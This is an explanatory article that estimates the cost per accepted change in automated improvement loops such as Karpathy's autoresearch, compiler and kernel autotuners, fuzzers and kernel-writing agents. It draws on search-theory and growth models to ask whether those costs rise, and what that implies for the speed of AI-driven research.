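# Do automated self-improvement loops face rising marginal costs per accepted change?

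## What does an accepted change cost, and how is it counted?

An automated improvement loop is a program that improves another program or a machine-learning model. It proposes a change, tests it, keeps it if the score improves, and starts again from the last version it kept. Engineers have long used such loops to tune compilers and to choose designs for neural networks. Older loops generated proposals by random mutation or with a statistical optimiser. Language models now write many proposals, and some loops work on the training code of a language model.

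Each accepted change may cost more than the last in two different situations. In the first, the searcher, meaning whatever proposes the changes (a random mutation, an optimiser, a language model or a person), stays fixed and uses up the easy improvements. In the second, costs rise even while the searcher keeps getting better, which would be a much stronger reason to doubt that AI research will speed itself up. Testing for either requires first deciding what to count.

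In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a small, public example of a self-improvement loop (Karpathy, 2026). A coding agent (a language model that can edit files and run commands) edits a short training script for a small language model, and the script then trains the model for exactly five minutes on one GPU. A second file, which the agent may not edit, measures the validation loss, which is the average number of bits the model needs to encode each byte of text held out from training. If the loss is lower than the best so far, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise, it reverts the edit and tries something else. The loop runs about twelve trials an hour, where a trial is one proposed change and its test. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the same rule as a formula for agents that revise themselves, in which the next version is the candidate if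 it passes and the current version if it doesn't.

### What goes on the bill

The model calls that produce proposals, the test runs, any extra runs to confirm that a gain was real, and the reviewer's attention all cost money or time. Their shares of the total vary a lot. SkyPilot is a tool for running jobs on rented computers, and *Scaling autoresearch* describes a run in which its makers gave the autoresearch agent 16 GPUs for eight hours. The model calls came to about $9 and the GPUs to about $260, so the model calls were about 3% of the bill. SkyPilot's *Research driven agents* covers a later project that sped up code running on CPUs. The model calls again came to about $9, but the machines came to only $20, so the model calls were nearly a third of the bill.

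The runs that confirm a change are easy to leave out of its cost, but skipping them risks accepting or rejecting the change by chance. Karpathy's larger training project, nanochat, has a public *Leaderboard* of how long it takes to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 evaluations. Before accepting the early March record, Karpathy ran the identical command seven times. The scores reported there range from 0.251 to 0.268, and three of the seven fall below the pass mark of 0.2565, so a single run would have had a nearly even chance of failing.

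Now the arithmetic. Suppose a trial costs *c*, a fraction *a* of trials end in an accepted change (the acceptance rate), and confirming each accepted change costs *v*. Then *N* trials cost *cN*, they yield *aN* accepted changes, and confirming those adds *vaN*. Divide total spending by the number of accepted changes:

**cost per accepted change = c / a + v**

If each trial costs $1 and one in ten is accepted, search accounts for $10 of the cost of each accepted change. If only one in a hundred is accepted, that rises to $100, even though each trial still costs $1.

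The formula doesn't include how much each change helps. If the average accepted change improves the target by *g* per cent, the cost per 1% gain is (*c/a + v*) / *g*. This cost can rise in three ways. The acceptance rate can fall. The gain per accepted change can shrink while the acceptance rate holds steady, which a log that only counts successes won't show. Each trial can also become more expensive, typically because the remaining gains are too small to detect in one short run or appear only on a larger model. Autoresearch mostly prevents this third kind of increase by giving every trial five minutes on one GPU. The machine cost of a test therefore stays flat, and any rise has to come from a fall in *a* or *g*.

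The cost of an accepted change also depends on whether time or computing is scarcer. The SkyPilot team estimated that its 16 GPUs took 8 hours to reach a loss that one GPU, testing one change at a time, would have reached in 72. The parallel search was nine times faster, but it used 128 GPU-hours (16 GPUs for 8 hours) instead of 72, or nearly twice as much computing.

### Karpathy's two-day run

In the larger run that made the project famous, Karpathy left an agent to tune a twelve-layer nanochat model for two days. VentureBeat reported that the agent ran about 700 trials and found about 20 improvements that carried over to larger models. Together, these improvements cut the time to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

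That is 35 trials per kept change, an acceptance rate just under 3%. The average gain per change is best calculated with logarithms, because improvements of this kind multiply. Saving six minutes cuts a two-hour run by 5% but a one-hour run by 10%, so gains made early and late in a project should be compared as percentages of the current run time, not in minutes. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. They also give the same figure, 11.5%, whether the overall result is stated as 10.9% less time or 12.2% more speed. Spread over 20 changes, that is just under 0.6% each, and dividing 11% by 20 gives nearly the same answer.

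The leaderboard run more likely used eight GPUs than one. The public version of autoresearch uses one GPU, but the leaderboard entry credits a private version. Tan, in *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, reports that at the time of the release Karpathy also had a larger version running on eight H100s, Nvidia's data-centre GPU. Karpathy (2025), in *nanochat*, says a twelve-layer test usually takes about five minutes on eight GPUs, which roughly fits 700 trials in two days. One GPU running twelve five-minute trials an hour would complete only 576 in that time.

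On that guess, the search used 384 GPU-hours, or 19 per kept change. Karpathy confirmed the combined result with five full training runs, which added 72 GPU-hours, or 3.6 per change. The total is about 23 GPU-hours per accepted change and 40 per 1% gain. At nanochat's quoted price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is roughly $70 and $120, excluding model calls and Karpathy's time. Each later training run saves less than two GPU-hours, so it would take about 260 runs to save as much compute as the search and confirmation used, unless the same changes also help much bigger models.

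Accepted changes on the leaderboard also differ greatly in size, so a count of them reveals little. Five days before the autoresearch record, a switch to a different training dataset cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02. In logarithmic terms, that one change was worth 31%, nearly three times as much as all 20 of the agent's changes combined. Karpathy had tried other datasets many times before without any gain, and those failures are part of the cost too, though nobody added them up. In the public version of autoresearch, the agent may not edit the file that contains data preparation, so that loop could not find a gain like this.

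### Average cost and marginal cost

All these figures are averages, calculated by dividing total spending by total results. They can't show whether the marginal cost, meaning the cost of the next accepted change or the next 1%, is rising. Suppose two runs each keep 20 changes from 700 trials, an average of 35 trials per kept change. In the first run, one change is kept every 35 trials throughout. In the second, 15 are kept in the first 100 trials and 5 in the remaining 600, so the number of trials per kept change rises from about 7 to 120.

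SkyPilot's account of its roughly 910 trials lets us divide the run into phases, which we need to do to see a trend. The table shows the cost of a 1% reduction in loss during each phase, assuming the $270 bill is spread evenly over the trials.

| Trials | Validation loss | Gain | Trials per 1% | Dollars per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–200 | 1.003 → 0.981 | 2.2% | 90 | 27 |
| 200–420 | 0.981 → 0.977 | 0.4% | 540 | 160 |
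| 420–560 | 0.977 → 0.975 | 0.2% | 680 | 200 |
| 560–700 | 0.975 → 0.974 | 0.1% | 1,400 | 400 |
| 700–910 | under 0.0001 lower | under 0.01% | over 20,000 | over 6,000 |
| Whole run | 1.003 → 0.974 | 2.9% | 310 | 92 |

The average of $92 is more than three times what a 1% gain cost at the start of this run and a tiny fraction of what it cost at the end, so it doesn't represent any phase of the run.

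The middle rows are less reliable than the outer ones. Because losses are rounded to three decimals, a gain of 0.001 could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.002. A worse problem is that three of the 16 GPUs were H200s, a faster model on which identical settings scored about 0.005 better because more training fitted into five minutes. The 0.975 in the third row came from an H200. That phase's total gain was only 0.002, so some or all of it may be due to the hardware. The steep rise between the first 200 trials and the last 200 remains after allowing for both problems.

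That is only one run, and not every run flattens as clearly. The software company Red Hat (2026) ran the same loop on a single H100 for most of a day, kept 29 changes out of 198 and lowered the loss by 2.3%. Stopping the run when progress first slowed would have missed nearly a tenth of that reduction. It came in the final hours, when the agent began to regularise one group of parameters that it had left alone until then.

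In Karpathy's best-known overnight session, 126 trials cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697, a gain of 2.9%, in 10.5 hours on one H100, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. That is under 4 GPU-hours per 1%, about a tenth of the figure for the two-day run, but the two figures are not comparable because the session's gain is a percentage of loss and the run's is a percentage of training time, and there is no fixed conversion between them. Comparing the session's early and late trials would also mislead. The agent began by re-applying changes that an earlier session had found, including a halved batch size, the largest single gain, so the early trials don't include the work of finding those changes.

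How much a problem has already been optimised can affect the compute needed per improvement more than any other factor. The company Prime Intellect set two agents to work on a training contest in which people had already cut the record to 2,990 steps. The agents used about 14,000 H200-hours to reach 2,930, a 2% improvement, or about 7,000 GPU-hours for each 1%. The total includes repeated sessions by both agents, so a single path to the record would have used fewer hours, and the contest allowed changes only to the optimiser and a few related settings. The gap from Karpathy's 40 GPU-hours still seems far too large for those two facts to explain. Most of the rest is probably because people had already found the easier improvements.

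A smaller gain in a run's second round does not by itself show that marginal costs rose. In a forum exchange between achierius and karpathy (2026), Karpathy reported that a second round of autoresearch cut the result from 1.80 hours to 1.65, a gain of 8.7%, after 11.5% in the first round. Whether the second gain cost more depends on how many trials it took. Karpathy had also changed the search between rounds by telling the agent to look for ideas in a neighbouring project, and the agent came back with new pieces of architecture as well as tuned settings.

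### What "accepted" means

Published autoresearch runs count accepted changes in two different ways. Tan describes a run that kept 15 of 83 changes (18%), Red Hat's kept 29 of 198 (15%), and Karpathy's eight-GPU run had kept 29 of 276 (11%) when Tan wrote about it. These three figures count changes that set a new best score inside the loop. Karpathy's two-day run ended on 20 of 700 (3%), but those 20 are changes that also helped a larger model, so the figure can't be combined with the others to show that acceptance falls as runs get longer. The 276-trial run may well be an early stage of the 700-trial one, since the dates and hardware fit. If it is, the loop had already kept more changes by trial 276 than Karpathy credited at the end, and some of the uncredited ones were presumably false acceptances or tricks that work only on a small model.

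Other systems use "accepted" even more loosely. Many evolutionary programs keep a pool of candidates and add a new one if it is good enough, or just different enough, even if it is not the best, so their acceptance rates can be high while the best score does not improve.

Review by a human maintainer is among the stricter tests for accepting a change. Willison (2026) describes how Tobias Lütke, the head of Shopify, applied a variant of autoresearch to Liquid, the company's 20-year-old template software. About 120 trials produced 93 commits (saved edits) and a 53% improvement on the benchmark. If every commit counts as accepted, the acceptance rate is about 78%. But the commits formed a pull request, a proposal that the project's maintainers must still consider, and maintainers look at more than speed. For nanochat, Karpathy requires a change to work for models of other depths too, and weighs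 whether it bloats the code or seems too esoteric, so a change that sets a new best score can still fail his review.

Unless otherwise noted, an accepted change is one that the loop keeps because it improved the best score so far.

### Why the trend matters

The loops interest people outside software engineering mainly because AI developers now use them to improve AI. In *The Karpathy Loop*, Kahn (2026) quotes a post by Karpathy that describes swarms of agents tuning small models and promoting the best ideas to larger and larger ones. "All LLM frontier labs will do this," Karpathy wrote. Kahn notes that the agent in autoresearch improves a different and much weaker model, so nothing it finds makes the agent itself better at finding things. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction between improving a program and improving the agent that writes it.

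Once the gains improve the system that searches for changes, that system gets better at finding improvements even as the next one gets harder to find. Which trend is stronger directly affects takeoff speed, the pace at which AI capabilities grow once AI does most AI research.

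## Why would each further improvement cost more to find?

Suppose a searcher proposes complete designs at random, each unrelated to the ones before, and the loop keeps a design only if it beats the best so far. The first design sets a record automatically. The second beats it with probability 1/2, because either of the two is equally likely to be the better one. By the same reasoning, the hundredth design is a new best with probability 1/100. The expected number of records in *n* draws is therefore

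**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58**

where ln is the natural logarithm. Kortum (1994), in *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth*, used this sum to explain why the number of patents in the United States had stayed roughly flat while the number of researchers grew.

Ten draws yield about 2.9 records on average, 100 yield 5.2, 1,000 yield 7.5 and 10,000 yield 9.8. To add one more expected record, the searcher must multiply the total number of draws by *e*, or about 2.7. In the cost formula *c/a + v*, the acceptance rate *a* is about 1/*n* after *n* trials, so the search cost of the next accepted change is about *c* × *n*, as much as the whole search has cost so far. If each trial costs $1, finding the next accepted change costs about $100 after 100 trials and $1,000 after 1,000.

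*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) proves that, for any continuous distribution of design quality, the chance that the next randomly drawn design beats the best of *K* earlier ones is about 1/*K*. The exact chance depends on how good the current best happens to be.

Real loops find improvements more often than blind draws would. Blind draws would set about six records in 198 trials, but Red Hat's agent kept 29 changes, probably too many for noise alone to explain. That agent edited the best version so far instead of drawing a new one from scratch, so each trial began with the earlier gains already in place. In the record model, the searcher uses nothing from its past trials, so a loop whose acceptance rate falls as fast as 1/*n* is getting little benefit from its past results.

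### How large is each gain?

The value of a record depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how quickly designs become scarce as quality rises.

If quality has a ceiling, gains shrink as the best score approaches it. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 9 random draws averages 0.9, the best of 99 averages 0.99 and the best of 999 averages 0.999. Adding 90 draws to the first 9 therefore raises the average best score by 10%, but adding another 900 raises it by less than 1%. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) give the example of a kernel (a small routine that runs on a GPU) that is already 50% efficient and so can improve by at most a factor of two.

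An exponential tail has no ceiling, but the chance of exceeding a score falls by the same factor with every additional point. Each record then adds the same number of points on average, however high the best score already is. If the average is one point, the best score is about 5.2 after 100 draws and 9.8 after 10,000. The average gain stays at one point but shrinks as a percentage of the best score, from 19% at 5.2 to 10% at 9.8.

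In a power-law (Pareto) tail, the chance of exceeding a score falls by the same factor each time the score doubles. Very good designs are less rare than in an exponential tail, and each new record beats the last by a constant percentage on average. Kortum (1997), in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, set out to explain why US research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant. In this account, the number of draws must grow exponentially to keep records coming at a steady rate, and productivity grows at a steady percentage rate only if each record improves on the last by a constant percentage. Among fixed distributions, only the Pareto has that property.

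The table shows how many more trials the next 1% improvement takes in each case. The power-law row uses a tail in which the best score grows with the square root of the number of trials.

| Tail | Average gain per record | After 100 trials | After 1,000 trials | After 10,000 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded, scores from 0 to 1 | Shrinks towards zero | Out of reach | Out of reach | Out of reach |
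| Exponential, one point per record | Constant in points | 5 | 78 | 1,030 |
| Power law | Constant in per cent | 2 | 20 | 200 |

Even under the power law, the next 1% improvement takes ten times as many trials to find once the search has already run ten times as many. For the number of trials per 1% to stay constant under blind search, the tail would have to be so heavy that the logarithm of quality itself followed a power law. Jones works through that case as an illustration of the method, not as a realistic model of growth.

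*Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (Muth, 1986) applies a model of random search within a fixed set of possibilities to factories, where the cost of making one unit often falls as a power of the number already made. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) explains the simplest version. Each attempt draws a new cost uniformly between 0 and 1, and succeeds if the new cost is lower than the current one. When the current cost is *c*, an attempt succeeds with probability *c*, and a success halves the cost on average. The average cost after *t* attempts is 1/(1 + *t*), which is 0.1 after 9 attempts and 0.01 after 99.

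Those are the same draws as in the bounded example, with the cost equal to 1 minus the score. A rise in score from 0.99 to 0.999 looks negligible, but it is a tenfold reduction in cost. So a loop measured by training time can show sizable percentage gains while an equally productive loop measured by accuracy seems to have stalled. Each halving of cost still takes twice as many attempts as the one before.

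### Small steps and connected parts

A loop that edits its best version faces an obstacle that does not arise with blind draws. The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher described it in 1930 in a geometric model of how organisms adapt. In the model, a design is a point in a space with one dimension for each trait, and its quality is its closeness to a single best point. A mutation is a step in a random direction. Nearly half of all short steps lead closer when the design is far from the best point, but when it is near, steps of the same length usually overshoot or go off to one side.

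The chance that a random step of length *s* helps is roughly the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds *s*√*n*/(2*z*), where *n* is the number of traits and *z* is the remaining distance to the optimum. With 100 traits and steps of length 0.1, the threshold is 0.5 at a distance of 1, and 31% of steps help. At a distance of 0.25, the threshold is 2 and only 2.3% help, so the same searcher needs more than thirteen times as many tries, on average, for each accepted change.

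Shorter steps restore the success rate. At a distance of 0.25, cutting the step to 0.025 brings it back to 31%, but each success then moves the design only about a quarter as far. If the measured gain also shrinks to a quarter, detecting it takes about 16 times as many runs, because averaging over repeated runs reduces noise only with the square root of their number.

Connections between parts slow the search further. In McNerney and colleagues' full model, changing one part of a technology alters the costs of *d* parts, including that one. Each attempt picks a part, draws new costs for everything it affects and keeps them only if their sum falls. When the existing costs are already low, the *d* new costs rarely add up to less. In the long run, total cost falls in proportion to *t* raised to the power −1/(γ*d*), where γ measures how hard it is to improve a single part.

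When γ is 1, halving the cost takes twice as many attempts if the parts are independent, 8 times as many if every change affects three parts, and 1,024 times as many if every change affects ten. In the three-part case, cost falls by about 20% with each doubling of attempts, a common figure in historical data on manufacturing. Adding parts without adding connections delays progress but does not change the long-run exponent.

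In the same model, a best-so-far curve can go flat well before the improvements run out. If some parts are much harder to change than others, they come to dominate the total cost, and that cost then falls in rare, large drops separated by long flat stretches. McNerney and colleagues also point out that the search in their model makes no use of earlier attempts, and that an intelligent designer should do better.

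### A test on software bugs

Fuzzing provides a large body of data to compare with these ideas. A fuzzer feeds a program random or randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes, some of which expose security holes. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, collected more than four CPU-years of data by running two popular fuzzers, LibFuzzer and AFL, on almost 300 open-source programs. The largest group was 263 programs from Google's OSS-Fuzz service, with four six-hour runs per program. A second group had 25 programs, each with at least one known vulnerability, and 20 six-hour runs per program.

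Böhme and Falk estimated what twice as many machines would find by halving the time stamps in their logs. This assumes that two machines do in one minute exactly what one machine does in two. Real machines lose some time sharing their results, so the method overstates the benefit of adding machines. Böhme and Falk also removed the example inputs that came with the OSS-Fuzz programs, because with those inputs the fuzzers often stopped finding anything new soon after the start.

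Each doubling of machines added roughly the same number of discoveries, so the number of machines needed grew exponentially with the number of new discoveries. A straight line through discoveries plotted against the logarithm of the number of machines accounted for more than 98% of the variation for the OSS-Fuzz programs, and more than 97% for vulnerabilities in the second group. By contrast, using 512 machines cut the time to find the same vulnerabilities again from 5 hours 40 minutes to under a minute.

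Böhme and Falk tested six more programs with AFL, and the results were less regular. On three of them, even repeated doubling failed to produce a steady flow of new inputs worth keeping. On the network tool Wireshark, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than 8 did. On the XML library libxml2, coverage instead rose suddenly. When Böhme and Falk extended the libxml2 runs to three months, they found two phases that each followed a different straight line, so a line fitted to the first phase would have given the wrong forecast for the second.

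Bug discovery follows the same logarithm as the record model but through a different mechanism, because a new bug counts as a discovery even if it is less serious than the last. Each new bug takes more inputs to find because a large share of random inputs trigger some bugs and almost none trigger others. In a simulation with 1,000 bugs of widely varying rarity, Böhme and Falk found the same straight line, with each doubling of inputs exposing the next rarer group. The pattern disappears if only one bug remains or if all the bugs are equally easy to trigger.

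All of this evidence is about a searcher that doesn't change. When Böhme and Falk asked security researchers on Twitter what the result meant in practice, several recommended building better fuzzers instead of buying more machines. One said that better ways of altering inputs could reduce the resources needed for each discovery by orders of magnitude, and gave the example of a fuzzer that follows the grammar of the files it generates. A better fuzzer shifts the whole curve because it makes some rare bugs common.

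### What pushes costs down

A discovery can open up new options. In what economists call recombinant growth, new ideas are combinations of old ones, so each new idea multiplies the number of things to try. Ten ingredients that can each be in or out of a recipe allow 1,024 recipes, and twenty allow more than a million. Martin Weitzman turned this idea into a growth model in 1998, and Jones combines it with Kortum's random draws. Each added ingredient doubles the number of recipes, so even if recipe quality has an exponential tail, each ingredient improves the best recipe by a constant absolute amount. If the number of ingredients grows at a steady percentage rate, so does the quality of the best recipe.

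In Jones's model, adding an ingredient reveals the quality of every recipe it makes possible, and the effort this takes doesn't double each time the number of recipes does. An improvement loop, however, has to run trials. If it had to test every combination, it would need about 1,000 times as many trials for twenty ingredients as for ten. Recombination makes improvements easier to find only if the loop can rule out most combinations without testing them. As Jones summarises it, Weitzman concluded that growth depends on our capacity to process ideas, since there are always more combinations than anyone can examine.

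Searchers also learn where to look. *Innovation as a search process*, a short note on Kortum's model, calculates the success rate with and without learning. Suppose the quality of each new idea is drawn from a Pareto distribution with exponent 3. If the distribution is fixed, the success rate falls to an eighth each time the quality of the best design doubles. If researchers learn enough to keep their worst ideas at half the quality of the current best, one idea in eight succeeds however far the technology advances, and the cost per 1% improvement never rises.

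The gain from a better approach can be large. Evenson and Kislev (1976), in *Stochastic model of applied research*, describe learning as a shift in the distribution being searched or the discovery of a new one. In their plant-breeding data, one station had a success ratio of 1 to 2,700 for nine varieties from a newer programme and 1 to 13,000 in the older programme over the same period. Staying with the old distribution meant nearly five times as many attempts per success. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) makes a related criticism of Muth's model and its successors, that they leave out the exchange between science and technology.

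Faster tests also help, but how much again depends on the tail. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. A searcher could therefore run 700 times as many trials of that kind in the same total training time. If the trials were blind draws, they would produce only about 6.5 additional records, since ln 700 is about 6.5. Those records would add up to a 26-fold improvement with the power-law tail in the table, but to almost no improvement if the score were already close to its ceiling.

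### One equation for both directions

Economists often combine these forces in an equation that goes back to Charles Jones's growth model of 1995:

**dA/dt = R^λ × A^(1−β)**

Here *A* is efficiency, defined so that doubling it halves the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The left-hand side, *dA/dt*, is the speed at which efficiency rises. *R* is the research effort at a given moment, including people, AI agents and the computing they use for experiments.

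The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much more progress comes from putting in more effort at the same time. If λ is 1, twice the effort produces twice the progress. If λ is 0.5, it produces only 1.4 times as much, for instance because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder a percentage gain becomes as efficiency rises. Dividing both sides by *A* makes its role easier to see:

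**growth rate of A = R^λ / A^β**

If β is 0, the growth rate depends only on effort, and the next 1% gain costs the same however advanced the technology is. If β is above 0 and effort per year is constant, the cost of each 1% gain rises in proportion to *A*^β. With β at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency raises that cost by 41%. With β at 1, the cost doubles, and with β at 2, it quadruples. If β were negative, the cost would fall as efficiency rose.

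The returns to research, **r = λ/β**, is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. This is exact when λ is 1 or when effort has grown at a steady rate for a long time. If each trial counts as one unit of effort and efficiency is the inverse of cost, *r* is 1 in Muth's one-part model and 1/3 in McNerney and colleagues' model with three connected parts. With an exponential or bounded tail, *r* keeps falling as the search goes on. Kortum reports that econometric estimates of the equivalent number for industrial productivity are generally below 0.1, so doubling all past research would raise productivity by less than about 7%.

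Treating *A* as a complete summary of a technology's state is a strong simplification. Two projects can have the same score but very different prospects if one has used up its easy improvements and the other hasn't. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) separate the improvements an agent can reach from those it can't, and note that a single score is a complete summary only in purely random landscapes like Kortum's.

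A β estimated from history is a net figure, because the researchers in the data were learning and getting better tools. That makes it more informative about the central question than any run with a fixed searcher. *Are ideas getting harder to find?* (Bloom et al., 2020) reports that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number rose despite decades of better design software and accumulated knowledge, so β for chips is well above 0.

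For AI, Cunningham and colleagues tentatively put *r* at about 1, assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling every year. They don't know how AI companies divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI agents, so their estimate of how fast effort has grown is partly a guess. If *r* is about 1 and efficiency keeps growing at a steady rate, the cost of the next 1% gain in efficiency doubles each time efficiency doubles. Whether AI progress could still speed up then depends on how much each gain in efficiency adds to *R*.

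## What happened to costs in compiler and kernel autotuning?

Programmers ran improvement loops on code decades before language models could write code. An autotuner compiles many versions of the same routine, times each one on the actual machine and keeps the fastest. *Automated Empirical Optimizations of Software and the ATLAS project* (Whaley, Petitet and Dongarra, 2000) describes an early autotuner, ATLAS, which tunes the matrix routines used in much scientific software. ATLAS generates versions with different block sizes, loop structures and instruction orders, and searches them in hours. Specialists took months to do the same work by hand, and the processor was often nearly obsolete by the time they finished.

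New hardware and software also made it worth searching again. The first GCC compiler for the UltraSparc processor could use only 16 of its 32 floating-point registers. A later version could use all 32, and rerunning ATLAS with it produced faster code.

Most early autotuners handled only one kind of problem. In 2014, Ansel, Kamil and colleagues introduced OpenTuner, a general autotuner that runs several search methods at once and gives more trials to those that keep finding new best results. They used it to choose among hundreds of GCC settings for four programs. A matrix multiplication program with little prior optimisation became 2.82 times as fast as with GCC's standard -O3 setting, but a heavily hand-optimised Fourier transform gained only 15%. Three settings accounted for 83% of the matrix program's improvement, which came in a few large steps, while a travelling-salesman program improved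 in many small ones.

### How quickly do the gains shrink?

Some kernels get close to their best speed within a few tests. *Towards a Benchmarking Suite for Kernel Tuners* (2023) compares random search with the best settings found by exhaustive or very large searches. It reports that two kernels reached 90% of the best speed after only 10 tests, so all later tests combined could increase speed by at most another 11%. Two others needed about 100 tests, and convolution and matrix multiplication needed hundreds.

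*BaCO* (2022) allows a closer look at marginal cost because it reports results after one third, two thirds and all of the trials. The BaCO autotuner fits a statistical model to its past results and uses it to choose the next trial. The full budget was usually 60 to 120 trials, with 30 runs per benchmark. The table shows average speed relative to expert-tuned code, across the 23 benchmarks with results at every stage. The averages are geometric means because one benchmark, on which BaCO reached 8.8 times expert speed, distorts the ordinary mean.

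| Searcher | After one third | After two thirds | After all trials | Cost per 1% gain, last third ÷ middle third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 2.1 |
| OpenTuner's search | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 1.9 |
| BaCO | 0.71 | 1.06 | 1.20 | 3.4 |

Costs rose for all three. Random draws from a power-law tail would give 1.7 in the last column, so the 2.1 for random sampling is slightly steeper than that model predicts.

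BaCO was the best searcher, but the number of trials it needed for each further gain rose fastest. After a third of its trials, it had already found code as fast as random sampling's final result. In the last third it gained 13%, less than random sampling's 16%, but it started that third with code about 70% faster than random sampling's. Ranking these searchers only by recent gains per trial would therefore put them in the wrong order.

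### The roofline

Hardware sets a limit that no amount of tuning can pass. The roofline model, which Samuel Williams, Andrew Waterman and David Patterson published in 2009, estimates this limit from two properties of the chip and one of the kernel:

**maximum speed = the smaller of (peak arithmetic rate) and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte moved)**

On a chip that can perform 100 trillion operations and move 2 trillion bytes per second, a kernel that performs 10 operations on each byte it moves can't exceed 20 trillion operations per second, because memory can't deliver data any faster. If the kernel runs at 10 trillion, it is at 50% of its limit, so its speed can at most double.

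Suppose a kernel takes 2 milliseconds after 100 trials, and the fastest it can run is 1 millisecond. Suppose also that every doubling of trials halves the time above that limit, as in Muth's simple model of search.

| Trials so far | Run time (ms) | Share of maximum speed | Trials per 1% gain until the next row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.00 | 50% | 3.5 |
| 200 | 1.50 | 67% | 11 |
| 400 | 1.25 | 80% | 38 |
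| 800 | 1.13 | 89% | 140 |
| 1,600 | 1.06 | 94% | 540 |
| 3,200 | 1.03 | 97% | – |

The cost per 1% gain rises about 150-fold, even though the searcher removes half of the remaining waste at every step. Real kernels reach this range. On Linpack, the benchmark used to rank supercomputers, Ansel and colleagues reached 86.5% of the theoretical peak of a four-core processor, so perfect code would be only 1.16 times as fast.

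The limit applies to a particular calculation on a particular chip. A new chip changes it, and so does a method that needs less arithmetic, moves less data or uses lower-precision numbers.

### Better searchers, same ceiling

*Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) presented AutoTVM, which tunes the operations inside neural networks. One operation on a GPU can have billions of possible versions, and testing one takes a few seconds. AutoTVM learns to predict which versions will be fast and runs mainly the most promising ones. The code it found ran about twice as fast as the code found by random search. Reusing up to 30,000 measurements from six layers of an image-recognition network made the search on later layers 2 to 10 times faster. Collecting those measurements also takes machine time, but that time can be spread over many later searches.

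*Ansor* (2020) describes a successor to AutoTVM that matched its results with far fewer trials. On an Intel processor, it took 6,403 measurements instead of 21,220 for the image classifier ResNet-50, and 496 instead of 6,220 for the language model BERT. Part of the reduction comes from a scheduler that, in effect, compares marginal costs. It estimates how much the whole network would gain from further tuning of each part, and moves on to another part when one stops getting faster.

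Ansor also found faster code than AutoTVM, because AutoTVM could search only within templates people had written. For most of the operations tested, Ansor's best version lay outside the space that earlier tuners could search. On one type of convolution, for example, it found code that let the compiler skip multiplications by zero. A loop's best result can therefore stop improving because the loop has run out of permitted changes, even when it is still far from the hardware limit.

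When two tuners search the same space, the better one mostly saves search time. *FamilySeer* (2022) compares Ansor with a tuner that shares what it learns between similar parts of a network. When both had enough time to search, the new tuner cut ResNet-50's run time to 12.84 milliseconds and Ansor cut it to 12.99, a difference of about 1%.

Pan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Compiler World Models*, found a similar pattern with a newer prediction model. With 64 trials each, their tuner's code was 1.37 times as fast as Ansor's on a GPU and 1.54 times as fast on a CPU. But when Ansor had 10,000 trials and the new tuner had 1,000, the results differed by only 2.2% on average. The new tuner needed about a tenth as many trials to find good code, though there is little sign that it reduced the number of trials needed to improve the code further.

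### Proebsting's law

Compilers themselves also improve as people add better optimisations to them. Scott's *On Proebsting's Law* recounts Todd Proebsting's 1998 observation that better compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years, or about 4% a year. This was a rough estimate. Proebsting assumed that optimisation made programs about four times as fast and that people had worked on it for about 36 years, which gives only an average rate.

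A blog post with the same title, *On Proebsting's Law* (2022), compared two versions of the open-source compiler LLVM released about ten years apart. The newer version took more than twice as long to compile optimised code, and that code typically ran 10–20% faster, compared with the roughly 50% that the law predicts. The post describes its test as unscientific. The test used one graphics library already tuned by hand, which left the compiler less to improve.

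A newer comparison fits the law better. ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* tested LLVM 20 and LLVM 22, released about a year apart, on the SPEC CPU 2026 benchmark suite. Scores on three computers rose by 1.5% to 7.9%, with an average of 4.7%. Most individual benchmarks barely changed, but performance on some more than doubled. One year's average can therefore depend heavily on which programs are in the suite.

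None of these tests counts the people working on compilers, so they can't show how the cost per 1% gain has changed.

### Agents that write kernels

Language models can rewrite a kernel's whole structure instead of only choosing from a list of settings. *Kernel Forge* (2026) describes the usual loop, in which each trial checks a kernel's output against a reference and measures its speed. Many of these systems use KernelBench, in which the agent must write faster replacements for a set of operations written in the machine-learning library PyTorch.

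Each trial takes much longer than in AutoTVM. *SpecGen* (2026) tested two models on ten KernelBench tasks, with 100 attempts per task. Writing a kernel took an average of 707 seconds with one model and 523 with the other, while checking and profiling it took less than 90. At 10 to 13 minutes per attempt, 100 consecutive attempts take most of a day. But in a 40-attempt run in *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026), compiling, running and profiling took 79% of the time.

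Model calls are fairly cheap. *KernelFoundry* (2026) reports that 160 candidate kernels cost $5.74 with OpenAI's o3-mini and $17.34 with the newer GPT-5.4, or about 4 and 11 cents per candidate. *CuTeGen* (2026) reports an average speedup of 1.71 times over PyTorch across 209 tasks, at $1.69 per task. A rival agent, CudaForge, cost slightly less, but its kernels averaged only 0.89 times PyTorch's speed, so the agent's design mattered far more than the small difference in price.

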